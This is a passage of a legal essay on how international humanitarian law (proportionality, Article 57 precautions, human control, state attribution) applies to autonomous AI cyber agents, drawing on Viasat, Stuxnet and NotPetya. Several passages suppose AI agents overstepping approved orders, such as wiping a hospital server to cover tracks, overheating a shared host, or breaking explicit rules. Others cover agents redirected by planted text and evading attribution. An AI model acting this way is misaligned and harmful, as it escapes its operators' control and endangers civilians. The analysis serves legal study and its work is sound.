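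Experience also changes what attackers can foresee. Robert Kolb, a law professor who also advises the Swiss military command, discusses this in the Lieber Institute's *Indirect or Reverberating Excessive Collateral Damage in Modern IHL* (2025). By one estimate, coalition attacks on Iraq's electricity system in 1991 led to about 70,000 civilian deaths, as hospitals and sewage treatment failed. Kolb thinks the attackers may not have been able to foresee this at the time, but that armed forces know it now. In the 2003 war, the US-led coalition struck switching stations, which are easier to repair than power stations. Similarly, since NotPetya, an attacker would find it hard to claim that nobody could have expected self-spreading malware to cross borders.

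When soldiers and civilians share a target, most of the ICRC's experts would count the loss of its civilian use as harm. One disagreed, arguing that the whole object has become military, so only deaths, injuries and damage to other objects matter. In 2013, a trial chamber of the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia took the same view as the majority in a case about the Old Bridge in Mostar. It treated the bridge as a military objective but found its destruction disproportionate, partly because residents could no longer get food and medical supplies. The appeals chamber later declined to convict anyone for the destruction, without deciding whether the attack had been disproportionate. If the target were a shared cloud server, the dissenting view would count civilian customers' loss of service only if it killed or injured someone or damaged something else.

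The experts also agreed that the economic function of a damaged object matters, so a working market shop weighs more than an abandoned garage. But they disagreed about whether attackers must estimate the owner's future earnings and whether serious mental harm, such as post-traumatic stress disorder, is an "injury".

Deleted records are harder to classify. If data is not an object, as most of the Tallinn experts thought, attackers can leave many deleted records out of the proportionality assessment. Gill would count the loss of records when it results from an attack on a military objective, unless the loss is trivial or short-lived. This is practical because nobody has to decide whether deleting the records would itself have been an attack.

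Damage weighs less if the victim can repair it quickly. Kolb notes that Serbia's state broadcaster was back on air within hours of being bombed by NATO in 1999, so the loss of broadcasts was too slight to be excessive (the deaths of sixteen people in the building are a separate matter). Margulies (2020), in *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities Below and Above the Use of Force Threshold*, suggests that an attacker can reduce the harm counted against an attack by providing a software patch for the side effects. That seems right only if the attacker has good reason to expect the victims to install the patch, and few network administrators would run a program sent by an army that had just attacked them.

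### The Viasat attack

The best-known spillover from a cyber operation against a military user began on 24 February 2022, as Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Attackers disabled tens of thousands of modems on a satellite internet network owned by the American company Viasat. Kolb attributes the attack to Russia and says it aimed to cut the Ukrainian army's communications. The attack also disconnected about 9,000 French subscribers for two weeks and stopped a German manufacturer from remotely monitoring some 5,800 wind turbines, although the turbines kept generating electricity.

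Cutting an army's communications on the first day of an invasion is a concrete and direct advantage. Losing an internet connection is neither death nor injury, so it counts as civilian harm only if a disabled modem is a damaged object. The attackers overwrote data in the modems' memory. Technicians could in principle restore the modems, but Viasat shipped tens of thousands of replacements to get customers back online. Whether the modems were damaged is arguable under a test that requires new physical parts, but they plainly were under France's test, since they stopped working until somebody acted to restore them.

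Kolb regards the case as doubtful because other satellites can often take over from one that fails, and because commanders usually cannot predict how the loss of one system will affect the rest of the internet. This argument is persuasive for distant effects such as the wind turbines, but less so for the French modems, since an attacker who can send commands to thousands of modems can presumably find out which countries they are in.

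If the attackers sent the harmful command to each modem, they attacked each one, including those in French households. A French household's modem contributed nothing to Ukraine's military action, so distinction would forbid disabling it before any weighing of harm against advantage. Its loss was "incidental" only if the attackers could lawfully treat the network as a single military objective.

### One strike or two hundred

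The proportionality rule is hard to apply to forecasts of rare disasters. For example, an army might run its logistics software on a shared host, a physical computer that a provider divides among many customers. An AI agent could disable the host. Planners think this would probably cause no serious injuries, but an ambulance dispatch system may depend on the host, and the dispatch system's backup may fail.

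| Serious injuries from one strike (illustrative) | Probability | Contribution to the expected number |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 0 |
| 2 | 4% | 0.08 |
| 50 | 1% | 0.50 |
| Total | 100% | 0.58 |

The expected number of injuries is each outcome multiplied by its probability, added together:

(0.95 × 0) + (0.04 × 2) + (0.01 × 50) = 0.58

About 86 percent of this expected number of injuries comes from the rarest outcome. An agent that reported only the most likely result would predict no injuries. The expected number also depends heavily on a probability that planners can hardly measure. If the chance of 50 injuries is 2 percent, the expected number almost doubles, to 1.08.

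The Tallinn experts disagreed about how to treat uncertain harm. Most thought an attacker should count harm in full if it is reasonably expected and ignore it if it is merely speculative. The planners would then have to count either 50 injuries or none, and neither matches what they believe. A minority thought that less probable harm needs less military advantage to justify it. This is closer to how a careful planner would reason, but expected harm can also mislead, because a strike with a 58 percent chance of injuring one person has the same expected number of injuries as the strike on the host, which could injure 50.

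Kolb writes that commanders in doubt do not have to assume the worst. He discusses an exercise in which a bomb might damage a laboratory and release viruses. If the commander has chosen a weapon that makes this very unlikely, the law permits the attack. The commander might still call it off as a matter of policy because a release would have such grave consequences.

Now suppose the army runs the same agent in 200 networks like this one, and that the outcomes are independent of each other. The chance of at least one strike that injures 50 people is:

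1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 87 percent

The expected total is 116 injuries. But copies of one agent share the same flaws, so they may not fail independently. In the extreme case, there is a 99 percent chance that no strike injures 50 people and a 1 percent chance that every strike does, which would mean 10,000 injuries.

What counts as one attack determines whether the attacker must consider the 1 percent risk from each strike or the 87 percent risk from all 200. Schmitt writes that an attack may consist of several strikes, but that current law provides no basis for adding up the harm from separate attacks or a whole campaign. States have likewise said that military advantage means the advantage they anticipate from the attack as a whole. If the 200 strikes are separate attacks, the attacker might dismiss the disaster as remote each time, although it will probably happen at least once. A reasonable commander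 has to expect the disaster if the strikes are a single attack.

When one order sends one agent into 200 networks for a single purpose, it seems right to treat the strikes as one attack. Gill similarly thinks lawyers should assess operations that combine cyber and physical weapons as a whole. The attacker would presumably want to count the combined advantage of disabling the enemy's logistics, so it should count the combined harm too. If different commanders order the strikes over several months for different reasons, Schmitt's limit applies, and only the army's own policy would require anyone to add up the risk.

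### Can software make the judgement?

In *Designing International Humanitarian Law into military autonomous devices*, Kwik, Zurek and van Engers describe a hypothetical targeting system designed around the legal rules from the start. They accept that some parts, such as telling combatants from civilians, may still be very difficult to implement.

The commander first sets a goal, which the system represents as minimum levels of military advantage. The system uses intelligence about the situation to list the available decisions, each of which combines a target with a weapon and a way of using it. It then predicts the possible results of each decision and their probabilities.

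Next, the system scores each result for military advantage and incidental harm. The scores ultimately come from people. Human annotators assign numbers to possible results, and a machine-learning model uses these examples to score new ones. The system combines the scores with the probabilities to calculate an expected level of harm and advantage for each decision. It then applies the proportionality test:

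incidental harm ÷ military advantage ≤ *p*

Here *p* is the ratio of harm to advantage above which harm is excessive. Suppose, for illustration, that *p* is 0.5. A decision that scores 4 for harm and 10 for advantage has a ratio of 0.4 and passes. If the harm rises to 6, the ratio is 0.6 and the system rejects the decision. Separate tests check whether the decision meets the commander's goal, complies with weapons treaties and keeps harm as low as feasible. The system ranks the decisions that pass every test by military advantage.

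Kwik and colleagues allow neural networks to predict and score the results, because the law already leaves much of this to a commander's judgement. They write the legal tests as explicit rules so that an investigator can see which decisions passed and why. This division is sensible, but it makes only the last step transparent. Perhaps nobody can explain why the network gave the harm a 4, even though anyone can check that 4 divided by 10 is less than 0.5. Using expected values also hides the difference between the strike on the shared host and one that might injure a single person, unless the annotators give mass casualties extra weight.

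*The Law of Targeting's Mechanisation and Objectivisation* (Vestner, 2024) describes a related model by Zurek and others that gives weights to the components of incidental harm and military advantage. Incidental harm includes deaths, physical and mental injuries, and damage to objects. Military advantage includes ground gained, disruption of the enemy, the safety of the attacker's own troops, and lower enemy morale, although CCDCOE notes that purely psychological gains are not a military advantage. The programmers of such a model have to take sides on questions that lawyers still dispute, such as whether mental harm counts.

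Critics object that civilian harm and military advantage share no unit. Vestner quotes the lawyer Yoram Dinstein, who likened them to apples and oranges and called the comparison "an art, not science". According to the US Defense Department's manual on the law of war, the comparison is often between unlike quantities. A program can divide harm by advantage only because somebody has put both on one scale, and the choice of scale can decide the result. If the annotators had doubled every harm score, the decision that passed at 0.4 would have failed at 0.8. In *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting*, Schmitt and Schauss (2019) use formulas to show how the factors in a targeting decision interact, but warn that reducing such decisions to mechanical calculations would badly distort their intent.

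Commanders already weigh civilian harm against military advantage, and can set limits before an operation begins. NATO, the European Union and several states use a method called collateral damage estimation, which draws on past observations and modelling to estimate how many civilians an attack may kill or injure. The commander then decides whether that number is acceptable. Similarly, a commander could decide that disabling one headquarters server justifies cutting off up to 20 civilian routers for a day, but no risk to any medical system. Because the commander has already judged what would be excessive, software can compare a forecast with those limits without a general formula for weighing routers against headquarters.

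This reply works for a narrow mission but is much weaker for an agent that chooses its own targets, because a limit suits only the target the commander set it for. Cutting off 20 routers might be acceptable when attacking a headquarters server but excessive when attacking a server that stores old training manuals. The commander would need a limit for every kind of target, and the agent would have to recognise which kind it had found. Margulies warns that autonomous agents cannot judge context and can be "brittle", meaning that small changes in input may produce arbitrary changes in output.

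Forecasts of harm from cyber operations are also likely to be less reliable than those for bombs. Armed forces have decades of data on what a given bomb does to a given building, but far less on which clinics depend on which servers, so a system that counts only the harm it can measure will tend to underestimate the total. The ICRC's experts noted that commanders may not disregard harm they expect just because they cannot estimate its extent precisely.

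### Why a forecast goes out of date

Even a good forecast describes a network at one moment. Cloud providers move virtual machines between hosts, hospitals change suppliers, and armies abandon servers. Suppose there is a 2 percent chance each day that the provider moves a critical civilian system onto the shared host. After 30 days, there is about a 45 percent chance that this has happened and that an assessment that was right on the first day is now wrong.

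The military advantage of attacking a target also changes over time. A logistics server may be very valuable to the enemy in the week before an offensive and almost worthless afterwards, so the same civilian harm could be acceptable before the offensive and excessive after it.

Repeated attacks can also use up civilians' reserves. An expert at the ICRC's meeting imagined a hospital with a generator and a week's supply of fuel. The hospital can cope when an agent first cuts the power, but if the power is still off on the eighth day and nobody has delivered more fuel, patients may die. An agent that renews the outage every morning cannot rely on the assessment its commander made before the first attack.

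The duty to call off an attack continues after launch, and Gill reads the law as requiring assessment at every stage. The design by Kwik and colleagues therefore repeats its tests until nobody can undo the use of force. A missile that nobody can recall reaches that point at launch, usually minutes before the harm. A cyber agent may spend weeks in a network between launch and the first damage, possibly without any connection to its commander or to new intelligence.

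The agent's own choices can also make the commander's estimate obsolete. Suppose the commander approved an attack that deletes the logistics software from one virtual machine. If the agent can't delete it, it might switch off the cooling to overheat the host, which would also take down the ambulance dispatch system. The estimate didn't cover that attack, so nobody would have assessed it.

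## Precautions and human control

An agent's commander has to take practical steps, before launch and while the agent runs, to keep it to the attack that somebody has assessed. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I sets out these steps, called precautions in attack. They are required in addition to distinction and proportionality, so an attack on a military server that causes proportionate civilian harm still breaks the law if the attacker skipped a feasible step that would have reduced the harm.

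### What Article 57 requires

The duty of constant care in Article 57(1) applies to all military operations, so it covers even an agent that only maps a network. The second Tallinn Manual interprets this duty as requiring commanders to stay aware of the situation throughout an operation. Heather Harrison Dinniss gives the example of an agent that poisons the data on which the enemy trains its AI system. If the poisoned data would make that system strike indiscriminately, the operation is not allowed.

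The other duties apply only to attacks. Attackers must verify the target, choose means that keep incidental harm low, warn civilians, and cancel or suspend an attack that turns out to be unlawful. They must also call off an attack if it becomes apparent that the target has special protection, as an army's field hospital does. If attacks on several targets would each bring a similar advantage, they must choose the attack that endangers civilians least.

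Several people usually share these duties. *Compliance with International Humanitarian Law* (Bruun, Bo and Goussac, 2023) reports on a workshop in Stockholm where 27 legal experts disagreed about the engineers' part. Some thought the duty to cancel an attack obliges states to build weapons that their users can stop. Others thought an off switch was only one feature a commander considers when choosing a weapon, and that an agent without one could therefore still be lawful in a few situations.

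### How much is feasible

A precaution is feasible if it is "practicable or practically possible" in the circumstances, including humanitarian and military considerations. An attacker therefore does not have to take every conceivable precaution. According to Margulies, a commander may consider cost, technical limits, the need to save a weapon for later, and the risk of revealing a capability to the enemy.

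Saving a weapon matters a great deal in cyber operations, because an exploit may stop working once the victim discovers it. Suppose a commander has one exploit that disables only the army's virtual machine and another that crashes the whole host. Margulies's reading might allow the commander to save the precise exploit for a more important target. But humanitarian considerations count too, so saving it would be hard to defend if crashing the host put patients at risk.

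Margulies adds that more precautions become feasible as technology gets cheaper and more common. In a few years, every armed force may have to make checks that only a few can afford today.

In the 2026 version of its position paper on autonomous weapons, the ICRC argues that an attacker who chooses a system too fast for anyone to stop cannot then claim that stopping it was not feasible. If another weapon or method would let a person intervene, or let the attacker warn civilians, the law may require the attacker to use that instead. The same argument applies to cyber agents.

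### From legal duties to operational constraints

An operational constraint is a limit that people build into an agent or its orders to restrict its targets, duration, spread or effects. The table gives examples for the main duties.

| Duty | What people do before launch | What the agent does while running |
|---|---|---|
| Constant care | Map the target network and the civilian systems connected to it | Reports connections that are not on the map |
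| Verify the target | Approve a target list, using intelligence from outside the network as well | Checks each machine again just before acting, and stops when in doubt |
| Choose means that reduce harm | Prefer reversible effects, remove tools the mission does not need, and limit copying | Stays within the approved addresses |
| Avoid excessive harm | Set a limit on civilian harm for each target | Stops if it finds civilian users whom the forecast left out |
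| Cancel or suspend | Set abort conditions and an expiry date | Shuts down on order, on expiry, or when it loses contact |

Each of these constraints has a drawback. If an agent shuts down when it loses contact, the enemy can easily defeat it by cutting the connection. A warning may give the enemy time to repair the flaw the attack depends on, so attackers will often argue that circumstances do not permit one.

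An expiry date is cheap and does a lot to keep an assessment valid. With a 2 percent daily chance that a critical civilian system moves onto the target's host, an agent that expires after three days instead of 30 cuts the risk from about 45 percent to about 6 percent:

1 − 0.98³ ≈ 6 percent

Engineers can also program an agent to stop when its confidence falls below a threshold. According to Bruun and colleagues, most, if not all, of the experts in Stockholm accepted this only as a fail-safe, because a threshold cannot replace a person's judgement about whether a target is civilian. Under the ICRC's 1987 commentary on the Protocol, commanders must seek more information even when their doubt is slight. An agent that stops should therefore report what made it uncertain, so that a person can investigate.

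### Stuxnet's limits

Stuxnet, the worm that sabotaged an Iranian uranium enrichment plant, had several of these constraints. According to Symantec's *Stuxnet Dossier* (February 2011), it searched for Windows computers running Step 7, the Siemens software that engineers use to program the small computers that control industrial machinery. It changed the code on these controllers only if the equipment matched a particular setup, and it hid the changes from the plant's staff.

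The computers that program such controllers are often not connected to the internet, so the attackers could not count on controlling the worm once it was inside and had to put every decision into the code in advance. Symantec infers that they first obtained the plant's design documents and then tested the worm on a replica of its equipment. In the terms of Article 57, they verified the target and chose their means before launch.

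Stuxnet's makers tried to limit how far the worm spread. A copy on a USB stick deleted itself after infecting three computers, and the later versions stopped spreading on 24 June 2012.

These limits did not keep Stuxnet inside its target. By 29 September 2010, Symantec had counted about 100,000 infected computers in more than 155 countries. About 60 percent of the computers were in Iran. From samples of the worm, Symantec's researchers traced 12,000 infections to ten initial ones at five organisations. They concluded that the worm had escaped through these organisations' work with their partners.

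The limit of three infections per USB stick is weaker than it sounds, because it doesn't cap the total number of infections. If every infected computer passed the worm to one new stick, and each stick infected three more computers, the tenth round alone would add 3¹⁰, or 59,049, computers. If the worm instead counted the rounds and stopped after three, it would infect at most 3 + 9 + 27 = 39 computers from one stick, but it might never reach a target that nobody could connect to directly.

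Most Stuxnet infections outside the target organisations were probably not damage in the legal sense, although Symantec called them "collateral damage". Stuxnet sabotaged only equipment that matched its target, and an infected office computer generally kept working. Its limit on damage therefore protected civilians much better than its limits on spread.

The expiry date was also later than the attack seems to have required. Symantec thought the attackers had probably finished their initial attack before anyone discovered the worm in mid-2010, but it could keep spreading for two more years. The worm could uninstall itself, and its makers could send new code to infected computers that were online, so they could presumably have removed many of the stray copies.

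Experts disagree about whether the Stuxnet sabotage was enough to start an armed conflict, so Article 57 may not have applied. Margulies mentions the allegation that the United States and Israel were responsible. If they were, only the customary rules on precautions could have bound them, since neither is a party to Additional Protocol I. Some lawyers think Stuxnet would have complied with the law of armed conflict if that law had applied. This seems right for the sabotage, but it is less certain that Stuxnet met the duty to minimise harm, because the worm was able to spread for so long.

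Stuxnet looked for an exact technical match, but a learning agent that judges whether a server "looks military" may be wrong in ways that nobody has tested. Its operators therefore need to rely more on limits that do not depend on its judgement, such as a firewall around the area where it works.

### Margulies's four precautions

Margulies proposes four precautions for autonomous cyber agents, which he calls reconnaissance, coordination, repair and review. He presents them partly as a proposal for how the law should develop. He also thinks a state that takes them should get some leeway when it responds to another state's unlawful operation.

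Reconnaissance, or mapping an adversary's networks, should happen before fighting starts because there may be no time afterwards. Margulies argues that espionage is required, not just allowed, where feasible, even if somebody has to enter the other country and plug in a USB stick. In his example, the state of Arcadia plants an autonomous agent in the government networks of Pacifica. When Pacifica attacks, the agent identifies the source and responds on a similar scale. Without the agent, Arcadia might have blamed Ruritania, another rival.

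Good maps help an attacker avoid civilians. But Arcadia's agent can also strike without further approval, so if Pacifica found it, Pacifica could not easily tell whether it was there for observation or for sabotage. And if every state had to plant such agents in its rivals' networks, each would have foreign software in its own networks that could attack at any moment. A duty to collect intelligence is much easier to defend if the agent that collects it cannot cause damage.

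Coordination means using several different methods to check the same decision. Suppose Pacifica alters unused parts of its code so that Arcadia's agent mistakes a government network for a civilian one. This might fool one model, but fooling two that work differently is harder. Margulies compares relying on one method to the Boeing 737 Max, whose software relied on a single sensor and contributed to two fatal crashes. He expects any loss of speed from the extra checks to be small and temporary.

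As with any second check, the benefit depends on whether the methods make different mistakes. Take again the classifier that wrongly flags 196 of 9,800 civilian machines. If the agent acts only when a second classifier with the same 2 percent error rate agrees, and their errors are unrelated, about four civilian machines remain on the list:

196 × 0.02 ≈ 4

If both classifiers make the same mistakes, all 196 remain. Testers therefore have to measure how often the two are wrong about the same machine, not just how often each is wrong.

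Repair means helping victims restore civilian systems that the attack has damaged. If Arcadia's agent accidentally disables software in Ruritania, Arcadia should admit it and supply a patch. Between enemies, a neutral organisation similar to the ICRC could pass on the patch, so that victims would find the patch easier to trust. Margulies concedes that repair is the least practicable of his precautions and the furthest from existing law.

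Repairing damage after an attack is a strange precaution because the harm has already happened, and some of it, such as the death of a patient during an outage, can't be undone. Attackers would do better to prepare the repair before launch, for example by having the agent encrypt a server's files and keep the key rather than wipe the files. This is already a choice of means under Article 57, so it needs no new law.

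Review means studying an agent's performance after an operation and correcting its faults. Margulies wants reviewers to be independent of the chain of command and to consult civilian engineers. They would change the agent's inputs one by one to find out what led it to attack the wrong system, then retrain it. This protects civilians only once the agent has been retrained, and if the army runs 200 copies at once, others may make the same mistake before then. A sensible commander would suspend all the copies as soon as one hits a civilian system by mistake.

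### Does a person have to supervise the attack?

Governments have argued about human control of autonomous weapons for more than a decade, mostly at UN talks on physical weapons. They agree that people may use software to help meet their legal duties, but disagree about when a person must exercise judgement.

The ICRC and some states argue that the rules require judgement in context, because whether harm is "excessive" or an advantage "definite" depends on values and circumstances that change. In their view, a decision therefore stays valid only if a person makes it reasonably close to the time of the attack. They also cite the duty to cancel an attack, which in the ICRC's view shows that advance instructions are not sufficient on their own, and neither are technical features such as automatic deactivation.

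The ICRC holds that an attack begins when the weapon is activated and that each target counts as a separate attack. On this view, a commander must make sure before activation that every possible strike will be lawful, across the whole area and period of use, which is realistic only under tight limits. The treaty the ICRC wants would therefore also limit the duration, area and scale of autonomous weapons' use, and allow them only where there are no civilians or civilian objects. People would have to supervise the weapons and be able to switch them off in time. Taken literally, the condition about civilians would keep cyber agents out of almost every shared network.

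The United States, the United Kingdom and Germany take a more permissive view. As Bruun and colleagues explain, the first two think that people may exercise their judgement well in advance if the technology and the circumstances allow it. Germany has argued that people need not keep physical control at all times if they have "sufficient assurance" that the system will act foreseeably and lawfully. It also holds that a system may lawfully deactivate itself. Supporters of this view add that autonomous functions could improve compliance, for example by pointing out gaps in the information about a target.

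The duty to cancel requires an attack to stop if a problem "becomes apparent", without specifying to whom, and this wording gives some support to both sides. An agent that detects a civilian user and shuts down fulfils the rule's purpose. But if nobody is watching and the agent cannot recognise the problem, it never becomes apparent, and the attacker would benefit from not looking. The duties of constant care and verification rule out such deliberate ignorance. So a state that leaves cancellation to software should at least have to show that the software can detect the problems a supervisor would notice.

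A middle position makes the amount of human control depend on the agent, its surroundings and the kind of attack.

| Factor | Less human control | More human control |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | Follows fixed instructions | Learns or adapts, so a person monitors it continuously |
| Setting | Stable network that the operators know well | Complex network that keeps changing |
| Use | Planned attack on a verified target: a person settles doubts, updates the assessment and can cancel | Reaction to an incoming attack: a person judges the target and the harm throughout |

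On this scale, an agent may attack without supervision only in rare cases. The target must be military, easy to identify from technical data, and cut off from civilian systems. Both the network and the agent must be predictable, and the agent must stop when in doubt.

Human control is worth little if the person has no time to think. *Speed, Scale and Disregard* (McAvoy, Rogers and Gillard, 2026) warns that in physical warfare AI systems can propose targets faster than people can properly check them. If an agent proposes 50 servers a minute, an officer who has to keep up has 1.2 seconds for each. That officer exercises less judgement than one who spent a day reviewing a list of five servers before launch and then let the agent work alone.

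### A defence that has only seconds

The middle position requires the most human control over agents that react to attacks, where people are least able to keep up. Suppose that, during a war, malware enters an army's air defence network and wipes five computers a second, and an officer needs two minutes to understand what is happening. If the agent has to wait for the officer, the army loses 600 computers, compared with ten if the agent isolates the affected part of the network after two seconds.

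Neither side of the dispute would require the agent to wait before isolating the army's own computers. Isolation is not violence against the adversary, so it is not an attack. The army must still take constant care to spare civilians, for example if ambulances use the same network and isolation could disrupt them.

Striking back at the server that sent the malware is different, because disabling that server may count as an attack, and it may belong to a clinic whose computers the enemy has hijacked. Once the agent has contained the malware, the officer usually has the two minutes needed to decide whether to strike back. The need for speed therefore justifies automatic isolation but not an automatic counterattack. This also follows from the ICRC's argument about alternatives, since isolation followed by a human decision is feasible and endangers civilians less.

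Armed forces already let ships' guns fire automatically at incoming missiles, normally with a person who can intervene. These guns are a weak precedent for automatic counterattacks, because a missile is military by nature and the gun destroys only the missile. The closest equivalent in a network is an agent that deletes the malware. An agent that disables a distant server is more like a gun that fires at wherever the missile seems to have come from.

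The permissive view is stronger if isolation does not work. Suppose the malware has spread to every radar station, and only disabling the enemy's command server can stop it before an air raid. Analysts verified that morning that the server is military and has no civilian users. A commander could reasonably authorise the agent in advance to disable that one server if it traces the malware's instructions there, and to do nothing outside the army's own network if the trace leads anywhere else. A person has then made the legal judgement a few hours early, whereas nobody has made it if the agent may strike any server it identifies as the source.

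### What defenders owe their own civilians

Attackers can spare civilians much more easily if the defender has kept military systems apart from civilian ones. Article 58 of Additional Protocol I requires the parties to a conflict, to the maximum extent feasible, to try to move civilians and civilian objects under their control away from military objectives. They must also avoid placing military objectives in or near densely populated areas, and take other necessary precautions to protect civilians from the dangers of military operations.

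The most useful precaution in a network is to separate military systems from civilian ones. If an army disconnects its command network from the internet, an agent that attacks that network is less likely to spread to civilian systems. Stuxnet showed that disconnection is not a complete barrier, since USB sticks can carry malware in or out. Defenders should therefore also help civilian operators keep backups, fix known flaws and recover from attacks, and warn them when an attack is coming. Private companies own most of the infrastructure, so governments need their cooperation to do this.

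Margulies notes that some forms of deception may also breach the defender's duties. If Pacifica disguises its military network as a civilian one, an agent that learns to detect the disguise may start to treat real civilian networks as possibly military.

Data centres are the hardest case, because armies and civilians often rent space on the same machines. *Why Data Centers Have Become Military Targets* (Hall, 2026) describes attacks in Russia and Ukraine as well as the Gulf. In October 2026, Klonowska and Schmitt treated both the location and the protection of data centres as part of the defender's duty to civilians, and stressed how much depends on peacetime decisions. In *Before the fighting begins* (2026), the ICRC similarly urges states to plan military objectives with civilian protection in mind before any conflict.

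The emphasis on peacetime makes sense even though Article 58 is addressed to parties to a conflict, because a government can't move a data centre out of a city when the first missiles arrive. It could require in advance that military software run only on separate machines, preferably in a separate building. Separate machines allow a cyber agent to disable the military ones without touching the civilian ones, but only a separate building helps protect civilian machines from a drone or missile.

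Separating military systems from civilian ones costs money and makes the military site easier to find. An army may prefer to spread its software across a commercial cloud so that no single strike can destroy it. Article 58 does not forbid this in every case, because it requires only what is feasible. But software is much easier to move than a building, so once a war has started, an army that can transfer its virtual machines to dedicated hosts will find it hard to justify leaving them on hosts shared with a hospital.

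The attacker's duties remain even if the defender fails to separate its systems. Article 51(8) of the Protocol provides that one side's violations do not release the other from its obligations towards civilians, including the duty to take precautions. The people who launch an agent into a shared data centre must still verify the target, limit the agent and be ready to stop it.

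## Who answers for what an agent does

When an agent disables a hospital because its operators failed to verify the target or limit its spread, investigators first have to find out which machines and which group carried out the operation (technical attribution). Lawyers then ask whether the group's conduct counts as the act of a state (legal attribution), and prosecutors ask whether any person committed a crime. Answering one question does not settle the others. US prosecutors have charged Russian officers over NotPetya, but Malik, Nayak and colleagues (2026) note in *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* that no public record shows who authorised the malware to spread beyond Ukraine.

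### Finding the machines and the people behind them

Investigators compare an operation's code, servers and choice of victims, and the attackers' working hours and habits, with those of earlier operations. The NotPetya indictment relied on disk-wiping code from the same unit's earlier operations and on servers that overlapped with those in a 2016 intrusion at the World Anti-Doping Agency. Investigators need several such clues. The second Tallinn Manual warns that even tracing an operation to a government's own servers is usually not enough evidence against that government, since somebody else may have taken them over.

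A clue is stronger evidence of who carried out an attack if few other groups would leave it. Suppose investigators think groups A and B are equally likely to be behind an attack, then find a piece of code that A uses in 80 percent of its operations and B in 4 percent. This makes A twenty times as likely as B, a probability of about 95 percent. Now suppose both groups have the same commercial AI model write their code, so that B uses similar code in 40 percent of its operations. A is then only twice as likely as B, a probability of about 67 percent.

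An agent can also rewrite its tools for each victim or imitate another group's habits. Attackers already hide behind hijacked computers, and agents could hijack new ones faster than investigators trace the old ones. Csernatoni and Pawlak describe Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, where about 17,000 people controlled more than 1.5 million agent accounts. A database error exposed 1.5 million access tokens, which a stranger could presumably have used to act under an agent's name.

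Commercial models create new evidence. A company that runs a model for its customers may hold their account details, their instructions and the model's replies. These records can reveal what the operators asked for, which a victim's logs rarely show. Anthropic could describe the GTG-1002 campaign in detail because the attackers had used its service. Attackers can avoid leaving such records by running a downloadable model on their own machines.

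### When an agent's act is a state's act

The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set out the main rules on state responsibility in its *Report on the work of its fifty-third session* (2001). The report's articles on the subject are not a treaty, but much of their content is customary law. A state is responsible for conduct that is attributable to it and breaches one of its international obligations. Whether an AI agent's conduct is attributable to a state depends on who runs the agent.

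| Who runs the agent | When the conduct is the state's | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A state organ (Article 4) | When it acts in an official capacity | An army's cyber unit launches an agent |
| A body with governmental powers (Article 5) | When it exercises those powers | A company that the law authorises to defend ministries' networks |
| A private person or group (Article 8) | When it acts on the state's instructions, or under its direction or control | A company that an army asks to disable one enemy network |
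| Anyone else (Article 11) | When the state acknowledges and adopts the conduct as its own | A government declares activists' attack its own and defends their servers so that it can continue |

Malik and colleagues stress that Article 4 is the right rule for a state's own agents. If a military cyber command launches an agent, nobody has to prove that the state controlled each step, because the command is part of the state. Samuli Haataja argues in the volume edited by Liivoja and Väljataga that a state could not escape responsibility by giving its software legal personality under domestic law. Responsibility depends on the software's actual connection to the state.

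### Proxies: Nicaragua and Tadić

States often work through groups that are not state organs. In 1986 the International Court of Justice (ICJ) considered whether the United States was responsible for violations by the contras, rebels who were fighting Nicaragua's government. The United States had financed, trained and equipped them, and had taken part in selecting targets and planning operations. The court held that this did not make the United States responsible for the violations, because that would have required "effective control" of the operations in which the contras committed them. The United States was still responsible for its own support for the contras.

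In 1999 the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia adopted a looser test in its *Tadić* appeal judgment. It had to decide whether Bosnian Serb forces were fighting on behalf of the government in Belgrade, which would make the war in Bosnia international. For an organised armed group, the tribunal required only "overall control". The state must help organise, coordinate or plan the group's military activity, as well as finance or equip it, but need not direct each operation. For individuals and loosely organised groups, it still required specific instructions or the state's public approval afterwards.

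In its 2007 judgment in Bosnia's genocide case against Serbia, the ICJ kept the stricter test for state responsibility but accepted that overall control might be suitable for classifying a conflict. A state's backing for a hacker group could therefore make a conflict international without making the state responsible for the group's attack on a hospital.

### Does autonomy change anything?

Haataja argues that autonomy makes no real difference to attribution. People set the agent's goal and launch it, so the law can treat it as a tool and focus on the people. This argument is easiest to accept when a state organ's agent exceeds its orders. Suppose a military unit tells an agent only to copy files, and it wipes a hospital's server to cover its tracks. Under Article 7, a state answers for its organs even when they exceed their authority or disobey instructions. In a 1929 decision, a claims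 commission held Mexico responsible after officers tried to extort money from Jean-Baptiste Caire, a French boarding-house owner, then took him to their barracks and later killed him. A state that answers for disobedient officers must also answer for software that its officers launched.

Haataja adds that software cannot act outside its instructions because it can do only what its programming allows. That is true of Stuxnet but misleading for a learning agent, which can break an explicit rule its operators gave it. This difference matters for contractors, because Article 7 does not cover people whose conduct is attributable only under Article 8. The state answers for their unauthorised acts only if these were incidental to the mission. If a contractor tells an agent to disable one factory's controllers, an attack on an unrelated bank is hard to call incidental, but almost any act would be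 incidental if the state's order was to "weaken the enemy's economy". A state that gives vague orders therefore answers for more of what the agent does.

The comparison with a tool works less well if an enemy captures the agent. Suppose hackers from state B's army steal the keys to state A's agent and use it to wipe a hospital's computers in a third country. B's army chooses the target, so the attack is B's, just as it would be if B's soldiers had attacked with a captured tank. A may still have to answer for leaving the keys unprotected.

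But B could redirect the agent without stealing anything, by planting text in a file that the agent reads and mistakes for an instruction. Because A's officers are still running the agent and can stop it, this is more like deceiving a soldier than capturing a tank, and the attack seems to remain A's. Whether A has broken the rule on distinction then depends on whether it took reasonable care against such deception. In practice, B may gain partial control, and no existing rule specifies how much control B needs before the agent's acts count as B's.

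When volunteers use an agent, its autonomy can strengthen the case against the state that supplied it. If state A gives volunteers an agent and they choose the targets, A has provided general support, which the second Tallinn Manual does not regard as effective control. If A names a target and asks them to attack it, they are acting on A's instructions. If A hosts the agent on its own servers, decides how it selects machines and keeps the power to stop it, while a volunteer only presses the start button, A's control should satisfy even the *Nicaragua* test. The ICJ thought the contras could have committed their violations without American control, whereas these volunteers could do nothing without A, which determines the course of the operation and can end it.

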